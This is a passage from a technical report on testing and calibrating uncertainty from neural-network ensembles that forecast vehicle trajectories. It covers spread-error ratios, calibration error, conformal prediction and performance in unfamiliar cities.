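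The proof by Hofman and colleagues removes much of the conflict. They ask which order of refusal gives the smallest expected retention area for a model that may refuse some cases. Because the weights $w_j$ decrease from the first case to the last, the cases with the smallest expected errors must come first. The best score for ordering the cases is therefore the expected error itself, measured in the same way as the error in the test. To estimate it with an ensemble, we take each member in turn as the truth, calculate the expected error of the combined forecast, and average the results. This average is the total uncertainty for that measure of error.

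For a choice among manoeuvres, where the error is either zero or one, the calculation gives

$$1 - \max_z \bar P(z),$$

one minus the highest averaged probability. This orders the cases exactly as the score that came first in the test at the SinD intersection does. The total entropy corresponds to a different error, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true manoeuvre, and it came second. Mutual information leaves out the motion part, so it orders the cases by an incomplete estimate of the error. Hofman and colleagues consider it questionable to judge model uncertainty by retention curves at all, since it is not the right quantity for that task.

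The path test at the intersection seems to contradict the theory only because it had already removed most of the motion uncertainty. Once the manoeuvre is known, the chance that the driver will turn the other way no longer contributes to the error, so a score that reflects this chance includes irrelevant information. The spread for the known manoeuvre is in effect the closest available estimate of the remaining error. Likewise, in the first table in this section, scenes with equal noise and no shared bias rank the same by $v$ as by error, but a junction with a large $s$ breaks this ranking.

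The choice between the minADE and the error of the most probable path makes a similar difference. At a T-junction where a car is equally likely to turn left or right, a good forecast set contains both turns, so the minADE is small whichever way the car goes. The most probable path is wrong half the time, and may then end twenty metres from the car. High motion uncertainty is therefore a false alarm if error is measured by the minADE, but a correct warning if it is measured by the most probable path. The spread should be tested against the minADE if the planner prepares for all the paths, and against the error of the most probable path if it acts only on that one.

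Hofman and colleagues prove their result only for choices among a fixed set of outcomes, and they stress that it requires the estimates to reflect the true expected errors. An ensemble whose members share a large bias does not meet this condition, whichever formula the engineer uses.

Model uncertainty is useful for a separate task, recognising inputs unlike the training data. Malinin and colleagues tested both this and error detection on weather data, using ten models that forecast the temperature and its variance. Total variance was better at finding forecasts with large errors, with 52.4 against 49.8 for the variance between the models' means on a retention score where higher is better. The variance between the means was far better at recognising data from unfamiliar climates and seasons, with an AUROC of 78 percent against 66 percent for total variance. The same pattern appeared when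 the models predicted rain, snow and other kinds of precipitation. Hofman and colleagues also found it for images, where mutual information was the best of their three measures of model uncertainty at spotting unfamiliar pictures.

The scenes with the highest uncertainty can be quite different from those with the largest errors. Marvi and colleagues looked at examples of each from their evidential network on Argoverse 2. High uncertainty mostly appeared where a decision was pending, as when a pedestrian stood close to a vehicle that might yield. The largest errors mostly occurred for fast vehicles going straight, where a slightly wrong speed adds up to many metres within six seconds. These are only a few selected scenes, but they suggest comparing the spread with a ranking by speed alone. If speed predicts the errors as well as the spread does, the members' disagreement does not improve the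 error prediction. An engineer should report this comparison next to the correlation.

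## Testing and correcting the size of the spread

A spread can rank scenes well and still have the wrong size. If every spread doubles or halves, the scenes stay in the same order, so the correlations and retention curves do not change. But doubling makes any region drawn from the spread twice as wide, and a planner that keeps out of it may give up a gap it could have used. Halving makes the region half as wide, and the planner drives too close. If a planner uses the spread as a distance in metres, the size of the spread therefore needs separate tests.

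### The spread-error ratio

The five example scenes had spreads of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 metres and errors of 0.5, 0.3, 1.0, 0.7 and 2.0 metres. The root mean squares of the two are

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04+0.16+0.36+0.64+1.00}{5}} = 0.66 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{0.25+0.09+1.00+0.49+4.00}{5}} = 1.08 .$$

Dividing the overall spread by the overall error gives a spread-error ratio of 0.61, so the spread is too small on average. Multiplying every spread by 1.63 brings the ratio to one, and the spreads become 0.33, 0.65, 0.98, 1.30 and 1.63 metres. This corrects the average size but keeps the spreads in the same order, so the Spearman correlation is still 0.80. Scene 2 now has a spread more than twice its error, and the error in scene 5 still exceeds its spread.

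Small ensembles need a correction. In a perfect ensemble, the true position behaves like one more member, because it comes from the same distribution as the others. If that distribution has variance $v$, the true position varies around its centre with variance $v$, and the mean of $M$ members varies with variance $v/M$. The expected squared error of the mean is therefore

$$v + \frac{v}{M} = \frac{M+1}{M}\,v .$$

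*Lost in Latent Space* (2025), a study of neural networks that imitate physical simulations, multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt{(M+1)/M}$ to correct it. For five members this factor is 1.10, which raises the ratio in the example to 0.67 and lowers the required scaling from 1.63 to 1.49.

### Why the members' spread alone should fall short

The derivation assumes that each ensemble member represents one possible course of events. This is roughly true of a weather ensemble, where each run simulates one way the weather could develop. But a member of a trajectory forecasting ensemble usually predicts a mean path, which averages over the road user's possible choices.

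In the notation of the previous section, the expected squared error, $b^2 + v/M + s$, includes the noise $s$, but the squared spread $v$ does not.

Scaling the spread to match the error would count noise as model uncertainty, and no single factor would suit every scene. In the earlier table of made-up scenes, the squared spread was 0.05 on both the straight road and the busy junction, while the expected squared errors were 0.21 and 4.01. To match them, the spread would have to be multiplied by 2.0 on the straight road and by 9.0 at the junction. Adding the members' own noise estimates to the squared spread gives 0.25 and 4.05, close to the expected squared errors without any scaling.

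An engineer should therefore compare the error with the total uncertainty. Even then, the two match only if the members' shared mistake is about as large as the differences between them. With five members, $v + s$ equals $b^2 + v/5 + s$ when $b^2$ is $0.8\,v$. Training does not enforce this, so the engineer should check the size of the uncertainty against recorded errors.

### A matching ratio can hide opposite mistakes

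A spread-error ratio of one does not prove that an ensemble's uncertainty is calibrated. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, demonstrate this for weather forecasts. They name three conditions that a reliable ensemble has to meet across all its forecasts. A member's forecasts must have the same mean as the true values and the same variance, and two members must be as strongly correlated with each other as a member is with the truth. On average, the squared spread, corrected for ensemble size, minus the squared error equals

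$$-(\Delta\mu)^2 + \Delta\sigma^2 - 2\Delta\Sigma .$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means between members and truth, and $\Delta\sigma^2$ is the difference in variances. $\Delta\Sigma$ is the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the truth. The sum is zero if all three terms are zero or if they cancel.

In one of their simulations, the true values have a variance of 1 and each member's forecasts have a variance of 4. The covariance is 3.3 between two members and 1.8 between a member and the truth. So $\Delta\sigma^2$ and $2\Delta\Sigma$ are both 3, and the spread matches the error. The ensemble also passes the rank histogram, a second common test, which counts how often the true value comes first, second, third and so on when sorted with the members' forecasts.

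Yet these forecasts are too extreme. The simulation's values imply that when the members average 3, the truth averages only 1.6. The spread is always about 0.84, while the typical error is 0.15 when the members average 0 and about 1.4 when they average 3. An ensemble of traffic forecasters with the same fault would predict braking about twice as hard as the braking that actually occurs. Although the ratio would still be one, the ensemble's regions would be much too wide in steady traffic and too narrow whenever it predicted hard braking.

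Dirkson and Buehner found the same pattern in five-day temperature forecasts from the Canadian weather service's 20-member ensemble. Over the southeastern United States, the spread matched the error after they removed the constant bias, but the ensemble still predicted unusually high temperatures too often.

Widening the spread can be the wrong correction even when an ensemble looks overconfident. In another of their simulations, the squared spread is 0.4 and the squared error is 1.0. The actual fault is again that the forecasts are exaggerated, and halving them all reduces both the squared spread and the squared error to about 0.1. Adding random noise to the members until the spread fits also makes the ratio of the two equal to one, but the squared error stays at about 1.0. Before widening the spread, an engineer should therefore check whether the forecasts vary more from recording to recording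 than the true paths do.

### Coverage and calibration error

Coverage is the share of cases in which the true position falls inside the predicted region. If a forecast is a bell curve in two dimensions with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, its regions are ellipses, and a score tells how far out a position $y$ lies:

$$r = \sqrt{(y-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(y-\mu)} .$$

This score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures the error in units of the forecast's uncertainty in the direction of the error. In the earlier example, the forecasts of the five members differed mostly along a line pointing ahead and slightly to the left. If the car ends up 2 metres ahead of the mean and 1 metre to the left, the score is 1.6. If it ends up 2 metres ahead and 1 metre to the right, it is just as far from the mean, but the score is 6.5 because the members hardly differed in that direction.

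The region for confidence $c$ contains all positions with $r^2 \le -2\ln(1-c)$. The limit for $r$ is 1.18 at 50 percent and 2.45 at 95 percent. The unscaled ellipse, with $r \le 1$, should hold 39 percent of the true positions. (In one dimension, the range of one standard deviation to either side holds 68 percent.)

Coverage can be poor even when the ratio is good. *BridgeSRDA* (2026) studies methods that reconstruct a detailed flow field from a coarse forecast and observations. One ensemble in the study had an average ratio close to one, but its 90 percent intervals contained only 70.7 percent of the true values.

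The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises coverage at many confidence levels. With $C(c_\ell)$ for the measured coverage at level $c_\ell$, it is

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\,C(c_\ell) - c_\ell\,\right| .$$

If the 50, 80 and 95 percent regions contain 40, 70 and 90 percent of the true positions, the expected calibration error (ECE) is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.083. Because the ECE uses absolute values, regions that are too wide can produce the same ECE as regions that are too narrow, so an engineer also needs the coverage figures to tell which is the case.

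### An ensemble tested on German motorways

*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn) tests both the ranking and the size of an ensemble's uncertainty. The test data come from highD, which contains drone recordings from six places on German motorways. The forecaster, X-TRACK, receives the first three seconds of each eight-second case, including the movements of neighbouring vehicles but no map, and forecasts the remaining five.

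X-TRACK forecasts the car's acceleration and its yaw rate (how fast its heading changes). A simple vehicle model then converts these values into positions, step by step. Chugh and Dorn had each member forecast a mean and a variance for both quantities, because small uncertainties in a car's motion grow into large uncertainties in its position. A constant acceleration error of 0.2 metres per second squared puts the position off by 0.1 metres after one second and 2.5 metres after five.

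They trained five ensemble members on 9,604 cases, with different random starts and small design changes, such as wider layers or an extra layer. For each case, they drew 16 random paths from each member and computed the total covariance from all 80. For comparison, they ran one network 20 times with dropout switched on. The table gives results on 2,747 test cases, including those of cVMDx, an earlier forecaster of a different type.

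| | Single X-TRACK | Dropout | Ensemble | cVMDx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE (m) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| FDE (m) | 1.76 | 1.79 | 1.49 | 3.80 |
| Correlation of total uncertainty with ADE | – | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| ECE before any correction | – | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Mean total variance (m²) | – | 1.32 | 0.75 | 4.04 |

The ensemble's ADE is 21 percent lower than the single X-TRACK's. Averaging several networks does not explain all of this improvement. When the members did not estimate their own noise, the ADE was 0.65 metres for an ensemble that varied only the random start and 0.58 for one with varied designs, both higher than the single model's 0.56.

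The ensemble's uncertainty ranked forecasts by error no better than dropout's did. Both correlations are for total uncertainty, most of which was motion uncertainty, so they give little information about the differences between members. cVMDx had the lowest calibration error, but its uncertainty gave almost no indication of which forecasts were wrong, so low calibration error does not ensure a useful ranking.

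For both versions of X-TRACK, the measured coverage was above the stated confidence at most levels, so the raw regions were mostly too wide. Chugh and Dorn also report a coverage of 62 percent for the ensemble's raw regions against a target of 95 percent, which would make the regions far too narrow and contradicts their own calibration curve. The figure makes sense if it refers to the unscaled ellipse, which should hold 39 percent. In that case, the regions are again too wide.

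Chugh and Dorn call both ensembles without noise estimates overconfident, because the regions held 25 percent of the true positions with random starts alone and 42 percent with varied designs. By the same reading, the regions should hold 39 percent, so the first ensemble's spread was too small and the second's was about right. The second ensemble had a much lower calibration error, at 0.08 compared with 0.25. The varied designs also differed in size, so the comparison does not prove that variety caused the improvement.

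### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the size of the regions from the forecaster's errors on cases outside its training data. Chugh and Dorn applied this method.

1. Set aside some recorded cases for calibration. They used 685.
2. For each case and each time step, compute the score $r$, using the total covariance.
3. For each time step, sort the 685 scores from smallest to largest.
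4. Choose a target, here 95 percent, and calculate the rank (685 + 1) × 0.95 = 651.7, rounded up to 652.
5. Take the 652nd smallest score as the scale $q_t$ for that time step.
6. In the car, the region at time $t$ contains all positions with a score of at most $q_t$.

The method works because the score of a new case of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 686 places when ranked with the 685 others. The chance that it is among the lowest 652 is therefore 652/686, or 95.04 percent. This holds even if the errors do not follow a bell curve, and however bad the forecasts are, though bad forecasts make the regions larger.

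On the test cases, the ensemble's corrected regions held 95.39 percent of the true positions, and those from dropout held 95.72 percent. The ensemble's regions were narrower, averaging 2.11 metres wide against 2.61 for dropout. The correction apparently made the ensemble's regions considerably narrower. Chugh and Dorn list smaller widths before the correction, 1.57 metres for the ensemble and 2.24 for dropout, but these also appear to be for the unscaled ellipse. A 95 percent region from the ensemble's raw covariance would be 2.45 times as wide, or about 3.8 metres.

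The overall size of the raw uncertainty does not matter in this procedure. If every variance were four times as large, every score would halve, so $q_t$ would also halve and the regions would stay the same. Chugh and Dorn tried rescaling the variances at each time step beforehand and found that it made almost no difference.

The five scenes show that the way the spread varies from case to case does matter. Dividing each error by its spread gives scores of 2.5, 0.75, 1.67, 0.88 and 2.0. For a target of 80 percent, the rank is 6 × 0.8 = 4.8, rounded up to 5, so the scale is the largest score, 2.5. It comes from scene 1, where the spread was small but the error was not. Because of that one scene, scene 4 gets a radius of 2 metres, although its error was 0.7 metres. For a target of 95 percent, the rank would be 6, but there are only five scores. That target requires at least 19 cases.

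### Limits of the guarantee

The 95 percent coverage is an average over all cases. If nine tenths of them are steady driving with 98 percent coverage and the rest are merges with 68 percent coverage, the average is still 95 percent. In *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore calibrate each type of driving situation separately, using recordings from the nuPlan dataset, and give separate intervals for the position along the route and across it. This makes the guarantee more specific, but each type needs its own calibration cases, which are hardest to find for rare situations.

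Their scores also depend on the candidate path that turned out closest to the actual path, which a car cannot know in advance. The intervals are therefore valid only if the planner draws them around every candidate path. A single ellipse around the mean can instead reach the required coverage at a junction, but it blocks the space between the two branches.

The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, as *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) explains. One set may contain few large errors by chance, and the regions computed from it will then be too small for as long as the car uses them. With 685 cases, the true coverage typically differs from the target by slightly less than one percentage point. A stricter rule ensures at least 95 percent coverage for at least 95 percent of calibration sets. It uses a higher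 rank, the 661st of 685 scores, and needs at least 59 cases to give a finite region.

Chugh and Dorn's guarantee also holds for each time step separately, so the chance that a car stays inside its regions for the whole five seconds is lower. If the errors at five moments were independent, that chance would be $0.95^5$, or 77 percent. Errors at neighbouring moments are closely related, so the true figure for those five moments lies between 77 and 95 percent. *Transformer-Enhanced Data-Driven Output Reachability with Conformal Coverage Guarantees* (2026), a control engineering study, describes a simple way to cover the whole path. The method keeps only the largest score over all time steps for each calibration case and takes the 95 percent rank of these scores, which makes the regions wider. Shu and colleagues instead model how the errors at different time steps depend on one another, to keep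 the regions tighter.

Finally, the new cases have to resemble the calibration cases. In the motorway study both came from the same six places, so the guarantee does not extend to other places. The calibration cases should also be independent of one another, because fifty cars from one traffic jam provide much less information than fifty cars from fifty recordings.

### An ensemble that ranked errors well and sized them badly

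A replication from robotics, not road traffic, gives an idea of how wrong the size of the spread can be. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examines a learned simulator of a four-legged robot, in which five ensemble members forecast the robot's state 50 times a second. The simulator uses each forecast as input for the next. The spread is the standard deviation between the members.

Over 100 steps, or two seconds, the spread had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the error. This correlation was calculated over all the time steps together, and both quantities tend to grow with time, so it can't be compared with the correlations of 0.33 and 0.34 on the motorway. The spread still ranked the errors better than the number of elapsed steps did. However, it was far too small. Only 4.6 percent of the true values lay within one standard deviation of the forecast, compared with 68 percent for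 a calibrated normal distribution. To reach 68 percent, the spread would have to be 6.6 times as large at one step, 31 times at 100 steps and 42 times at 368.

Singh attributes the shortfall to two causes. The five members are small heads on one shared trunk, and 89 percent of each member's parameters are identical to those of the others. The simulator also feeds the members' average forecast back to all of them at every step, so their differences cannot build up as the error does. When Singh let each member continue from its own forecasts, coverage rose from 4.6 to 33 percent. Five separately trained members, run in the same way, reached 60 percent, though on only four test runs. Traffic forecasters that predict positions one step at a time face the same choice between feeding back the average and letting each member continue from its own forecasts.

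The members' own noise estimates could not make up the difference because the training loss was faulty. It measured the squared error of a random draw from each member's forecast, which averages $(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$. This is smallest when $\sigma$ is zero, however noisy the data are. Nayak and Eskandarian use a loss without this fault.

Singh then fitted one scaling factor for each forecast length on nine recordings and tested it on the tenth. Coverage within one standard deviation came close to 68 percent. At 100 steps, coverage within two standard deviations was 84 percent instead of 95, because very large errors were more common than under a bell curve. A factor that suits one confidence level can therefore fail at another, so an engineer who needs a 95 percent region should fit the scale at 95 percent, as conformal prediction does. On recordings that Singh's own models had not seen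 in training, the factors brought coverage close enough to the target in only 72 of 180 checks. The data cover about three minutes of one robot with one gait, so these factors will not apply to other systems.

### A separate correction for each forecast

A single factor per time step scales the spread of all forecasts in the same proportion. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CCTR*, calculate a separate factor for each forecast, which can also change how the forecasts rank by spread. They used the Argoverse data and single models that forecast a mean and a variance. Most of the variances were too small by their measure, but about 14 percent were too large, and increasing every variance by one common factor would have made these worse. A small additional network therefore calculates the factors from the speeds, accelerations, distances to other vehicles and road layout. They also added a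 term to the training loss that pushes each variance towards the squared error.

Their evidence for overconfidence is weaker than it looks. They count a case as covered at level $p$ only if the true position lies below the forecast's $p$-quantile along both axes. If the errors along the two axes are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecast meets this condition with probability $p^2$, or 25 percent at the 50 percent level. Such a forecast would have a calibration error of about 0.17, which is higher than the 0.149 to 0.157 of the uncorrected models.

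The planning results do not depend on that definition. Cao and colleagues had a planner treat an oval, sized by the variance, around each forecast position as possibly occupied. They measured how far the planned path was from a human driver's path. With one forecaster and a planner that had learned from human driving, this error was 3.47 without correction, 2.70 with a common factor for all forecasts and 2.15 with separate factors. The common factor did not change the ranking, so the improvement from 3.47 to 2.70 came from the size alone.

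Cao and colleagues also tried an uncorrected ensemble. Its planning error was 4.01, worse than the single model's 3.47 without correction and 2.15 with it. They did not calibrate the ensemble, so it is unknown how well it would have done with a corrected spread.

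## Testing the spread on unfamiliar roads and traffic

Most of the tests so far used recordings from the same places as the training data. On the road, a car also encounters conditions that differ from the training data (distribution shift), for example when a company extends its service to a new city, when snow falls or when a sensor fails. An ensemble should be most useful in these conditions, because its members' forecasts tend to differ more where they had little training data.

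Studies often do not separate whether the spread rises on unfamiliar data from whether it still ranks the errors there, but the answers can differ. Suppose two ensembles make the same forecasts as each other, both in the city where they were trained and in a new one, and differ only in their spreads. The figures in this example are invented and in metres.

| Scene | Error | Spread of ensemble A | Spread of ensemble B |
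|---|---|---|---|
| Home 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Home 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Home 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| New city 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| New city 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| New city 3 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Ensemble A's spread is larger in every new-city scene than in any home scene, so it separates the two cities with an AUROC of 100 percent, but it ranks the scenes within the new city in reverse order. Ensemble B ranks them perfectly, but its spread takes the same values as at home, so its AUROC for recognising the new city is 50 percent, the chance level. A company deciding whether its cars are ready for the city would prefer A, while a planner choosing which of two cars to give more room would prefer B.

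B's spread is also too small. It is 0.6 times the error in the home city and 0.3 times the error in the new city, so a scaling factor fitted in the home city would leave the regions in the new city half as wide as they should be.

### Building the test

The most realistic test keeps a whole place out of the training data. Itkina and Kochenderfer trained their forecasters on recordings from Singapore, where people drive on the left, excluding any whose description mentioned a roundabout or a big street. The unfamiliar data were recordings from Boston with "roundabout" in the description. Because a description covers a whole recording, some of the supposedly unfamiliar cases are ordinary straight roads. This may be one reason the ensembles recognised the unfamiliar cases in only 55 percent of pairs, but it can't be the only one, since the evidential network reached 84 percent on the same data.

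An engineer can also remove one manoeuvre from the training data, such as every left turn, and then test on left turns. The engineer then knows exactly what is unfamiliar to the forecaster. But removing a common manoeuvre shrinks the training set a lot, which may make the forecaster worse at everything.

An engineer can test the spread without further training by deleting lanes from the map or scrambling a car's recorded past, then running the trained ensemble on the damaged inputs. These inputs resemble a fault in the perception software more than an unfamiliar road.

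Whatever the test design, the new cases may be harder as well as unfamiliar. A busy junction in another city produces large errors even for a forecaster trained there. To separate the two effects, the engineer can train a second ensemble on data that include the new kind of scene and run both ensembles on the same test cases. The differences in their error and spread show how much of each comes from unfamiliarity.

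### New cities in the Shifts benchmark

The largest test of this kind uses the driving part of the Shifts collection. The self-driving fleet of Yandex, a Russian technology company, recorded 600,000 ten-second scenes in six places. Malinin and colleagues trained on 388,406 scenes from Moscow without rain, sleet or snow. They evaluated on 26,865 more such scenes and on 9,939 scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor in any weather, about two thirds of them from Ann Arbor. The forecaster predicts the last five seconds of each scene from the first five.

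They tested behavioural cloning (BC), a recurrent network, and the deep imitative model (DIM). Both forecast one position after another, but DIM's forecasts seem to vary more, which helps when a car could do several things and hurts when the road leaves little choice. The table gives the ADE in metres, weighted by the probability of each path, and the areas under two retention curves that cover Moscow and the new cities together. One curve uses the weighted ADE as the error, and the other uses a likelihood score that is high when the true path lies far from all forecast paths. A smaller area is better for both curves. The last column gives the AUROC for telling new-city cases from Moscow cases by their uncertainty.

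| Model | Members | Error, Moscow | Error, new cities | Area, weighted ADE | Area, likelihood | AUROC for new cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 1 | 1.104 | 1.407 | 0.293 | 12.91 | 52.8% |
| BC | 5 | 1.028 | 1.299 | 0.258 | 10.57 | 52.1% |
| DIM | 1 | 1.551 | 1.883 | 0.458 | 14.32 | 51.8% |
| DIM | 5 | 1.424 | 1.754 | 0.411 | 15.16 | 50.9% |

Ensembles of five models made smaller errors than single models, both in Moscow and in the new cities, but they did not make the forecasts more resistant to the change of city. The error of a single BC model was 27 percent higher in the new cities than in Moscow, and the error of an ensemble of five BC models was 26 percent higher.

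For BC, the retention area on the weighted ADE fell 12 percent, from 0.293 to 0.258. The error over all evaluation scenes fell 7 percent, from 1.164 to 1.082 metres, so more than half of the improvement came from better forecasts and the rest from better ordering of the scenes by uncertainty. For DIM, adding ensemble members made the retention area on the likelihood score worse, raising it from 14.32 to 15.16.

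The uncertainty score hardly distinguished the new cities from Moscow. Adding members to the ensemble did not help, and on the development data, which came from three other places, some ensembles did slightly worse than guessing. But this score is the negated mean of the log-likelihoods, which mostly reflects total uncertainty. A variant that subtracts the standard deviation between members reached 51.4 percent with five BC models and 51.2 percent with five DIM models. Malinin and colleagues suspect that motion uncertainty is high in all the scenes. They did not test the disagreement between members by itself on the driving data, although on their weather data it recognised unfamiliar climates much better than total variance did.

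The appendix also gives the retention results for Moscow and the new cities separately, so the ranking can be checked within the new cities. For five BC models and the likelihood score, the area divided by the mean error is 9.20 / 57.75 = 0.16 in Moscow and 16.85 / 95.00 = 0.18 in the new cities, against 0.5 for a random order. For five DIM models, the ratios are 0.26 and 0.29. The uncertainty therefore ranked the errors almost as well in the new cities as in Moscow, even though it could not distinguish Moscow from the new cities. These models behave like ensemble B in the invented example.

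The likelihood score grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a few very bad forecasts dominate it and make most of these ratios look good. The small difference between Moscow and the new cities is more informative than the ratios.

### A score from gradients

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) found in *Forecasting the Past* that a single model can recognise the new cities much better on the same benchmark. Their method forecasts the road user's past, which the car already knows, so it can check the forecast immediately.

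1. Take a trained forecaster and freeze the part that turns a scene into a list of numbers, called the encoder.
2. Split each road user's recorded past into two halves.
3. Train an additional network, the decoder, to forecast the second half from the encoder's description of the first.
4. In the car, make this forecast and compute its loss $L_{\text{past}}$ against the second half, which the car has already observed.
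5. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to $h$, the numbers that enter the decoder's last layer. Its length is the score:

$$S = \lVert \nabla_h L_{\text{past}} \rVert_2 .$$

The gradient measures how much the loss would change with small changes in $h$. A large value means that the network's internal description of the scene would have to shift a lot to fit what the car observed. The original forecaster isn't modified, so its accuracy doesn't change. In a simulator, calculating the score took 3 to 4 milliseconds.

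The method reached an AUROC of 71.0 percent on the Shifts data, compared with 56.8 percent for the best earlier method. Using the loss $L_{\text{past}}$ as the score gave only 51 percent, which is close to chance, so a poor forecast of the past does not by itself indicate a new city.

An AUROC of 71 percent is still modest for an alarm. If the scores in Moscow and the new cities follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm that goes off in 5 percent of Moscow cases would catch about 19 percent of cases from the new cities. At an AUROC of 52 percent, roughly what the ensembles reached, it would catch about 6 percent.

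De Vita and colleagues also removed manoeuvres from the original Argoverse data. They trained one forecaster without right turns, one without left turns and one without cars whose top speed was above the median. Their score detected the missing cases with AUROCs of 71.3, 70.3 and 79.2 percent, compared with 61.0, 55.2 and 70.8 percent for the best of three standard methods for finding unusual data. In these tests, however, unfamiliar cases often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the reverse of the expected relation. The results also varied more between repeated runs than those on Shifts. The researchers suspect that training did not converge properly after they had removed so much data. Such a reversal would be a serious problem in a car, because a monitor has to be set beforehand to treat either high or low scores as the warning sign.

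In a third experiment, they had a learned planner drive a simulated car and computed the score one second before each crash. At a simulated intersection, the score separated 1,000 crashes from 1,000 safe drives with an AUROC of 96.1 percent, compared with 67.9 percent for the best alternative. The simulator is much simpler than real traffic, and the network had trained only on drives without a crash.

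None of these tests checks whether forecasts with a larger gradient have larger errors. The comparison uses the ensemble results that Malinin and colleagues published, so the gradient score has beaten a measure of total uncertainty but has not been compared with the spread between members.

### Is a new city a fair test?

A car that follows its lane in Ann Arbor may behave just like one in Moscow. If so, an ensemble is right to have a small spread for it, and the test counts this as a failure. Suppose that a share $q$ of the new-city cases is truly unfamiliar, that the uncertainty is higher for all of them than for any Moscow case, and that the remaining new-city cases are indistinguishable from Moscow. Then

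$$\text{AUROC} = q + \frac{1-q}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{q}{2} .$$

With one unfamiliar case in five, even a perfect ensemble would reach only 60 percent.

Several details of the Shifts data make the contrast smaller than the difference in cities implies. Most vehicles are standing still or moving forward. Across all the evaluation recordings, those labels occur about 847,000 times, compared with about 56,000 for moving left or right. The forecasters receive a map and the positions and speeds of road users but no camera images, so snow affects their inputs only through the way people drive in it and through errors in the perception software. Yandex also chose scenes in which its forecaster had made mistakes, so the Moscow scenes are probably harder than everyday traffic there.

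But similar driving does not fully explain the results near 50 percent. Forecast errors were about a quarter higher in the new cities, so something that affected the forecasts had changed. By the formula above, a gradient score of 71 percent would also require a recognisable difference in at least 42 percent of the new-city cases. Some of these differences may be harmless, such as wider lanes or a different level of noise in the measured positions.

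The city label is therefore a poor test of model uncertainty, and Malinin and colleagues prefer to judge uncertainty by how well it follows the error. They point out that a model may predict well under some kinds of shift, where its uncertainty should be low, and may fail on rare cases from its own training area. Their data would also allow the comparison with a second ensemble, because the full collection contains 19,349 training scenes from Ann Arbor that the standard split leaves out.

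### Disagreement at foreign intersections

The results on disagreement between members come from a failure-detection study by Shao and colleagues, who trained five members at one intersection in China and ran them, unchanged, at one in Bulgaria and another in the United States. The first three columns show the average uncertainty about the choice among four manoeuvres, in nats. The next two give the AUROC for detecting wrongly predicted manoeuvres, first using the highest averaged probability as the score and then using the disagreement (mutual information). The last column gives the improvement score for the forecast path, which is the share of the removable error that sorting by spread removed.

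| Test intersection | Total | Motion | Disagreement | AUROC, highest probability | AUROC, disagreement | Improvement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (training site) | 0.318 | 0.250 | 0.068 | 0.918 | 0.864 | 0.725 |
| Bulgaria | 0.299 | 0.199 | 0.100 | 0.912 | 0.863 | 0.656 |
| United States | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.148 | 0.793 | 0.752 | 0.617 |

The ensemble members' disagreement was 50% higher in Bulgaria than at the intersection in the training data, and more than twice as high in the United States. Total uncertainty was nevertheless lower in Bulgaria because the members were, on average, more certain of their own choices there. A monitor that used total uncertainty would have rated the Bulgarian intersection as slightly easier than the one in the training data, even though the forecasts there were worse.

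This is good evidence that disagreement reacts to unfamiliar traffic. The entropy of a choice among manoeuvres also has an advantage over spreads in metres, because it doesn't grow with speed. But the figures are averages over each intersection, so they don't show how much the individual cases overlap, and a monitor has to judge each case separately.

Disagreement was again worse than the simple probability score at finding wrong forecasts, both at the home site and at the two foreign sites. It was the best score for detecting the new intersections but the worst for finding mistakes within them. The ranking held up in Bulgaria but weakened in the United States, where even the best scores found a wrong manoeuvre in only 79 percent of pairs.

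The spread between ensemble members ranked errors in the forecast paths less well abroad than at home, but still usefully. The average error under the retention curve rose from 0.119 metres at home to 0.210 in Bulgaria and 0.413 in the United States, so a planner that filtered its forecasts by spread would still have used much less accurate forecasts abroad. The path results, both at home and abroad, assume that the true manoeuvre is known.

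### What drives the error and what drives the spread

The same research group looked more closely at traffic in *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023). They used a forecaster that predicts one path per road user over three seconds, based on the previous three seconds. They again built five-member ensembles and measured the spread by the average predictive entropy. For each road user at the Chinese intersection, they calculated features of its movement and surroundings and tested which were associated with the error and the spread.

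Higher acceleration of the road user was most strongly linked to larger errors, followed by higher speed and then by faster changes of direction. The surrounding traffic hardly mattered. The researchers counted the neighbours within 10, 20, 30 and 50 metres, weighted them by distance and estimated how many were on a collision course, but none of these measures had a Spearman correlation above 0.2 with the error or the spread. This surprised them, because forecasters include the surrounding traffic because it is supposed to influence movement.

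They then trained a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees, to predict the error and the spread from these features. The most important feature for predicting the error was the average acceleration over the next three seconds, while for the spread it was the current speed. This makes sense because an ensemble can calculate its spread only from what has already happened. If a car drives steadily and then brakes hard, its forecast will tend to have a large error but an ordinary spread.

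Other patterns were the same for errors and spreads. Both were larger for cars that turned than for cars going straight, and for cars that ran a red or yellow light than for cars that obeyed it. They were also larger while a car was inside the intersection and just before it entered, when it could still stop or choose a direction. U-turns, which this report often uses as an example of a rare manoeuvre, had small errors, probably because drivers make them slowly and an error in metres depends more on speed than on rarity.

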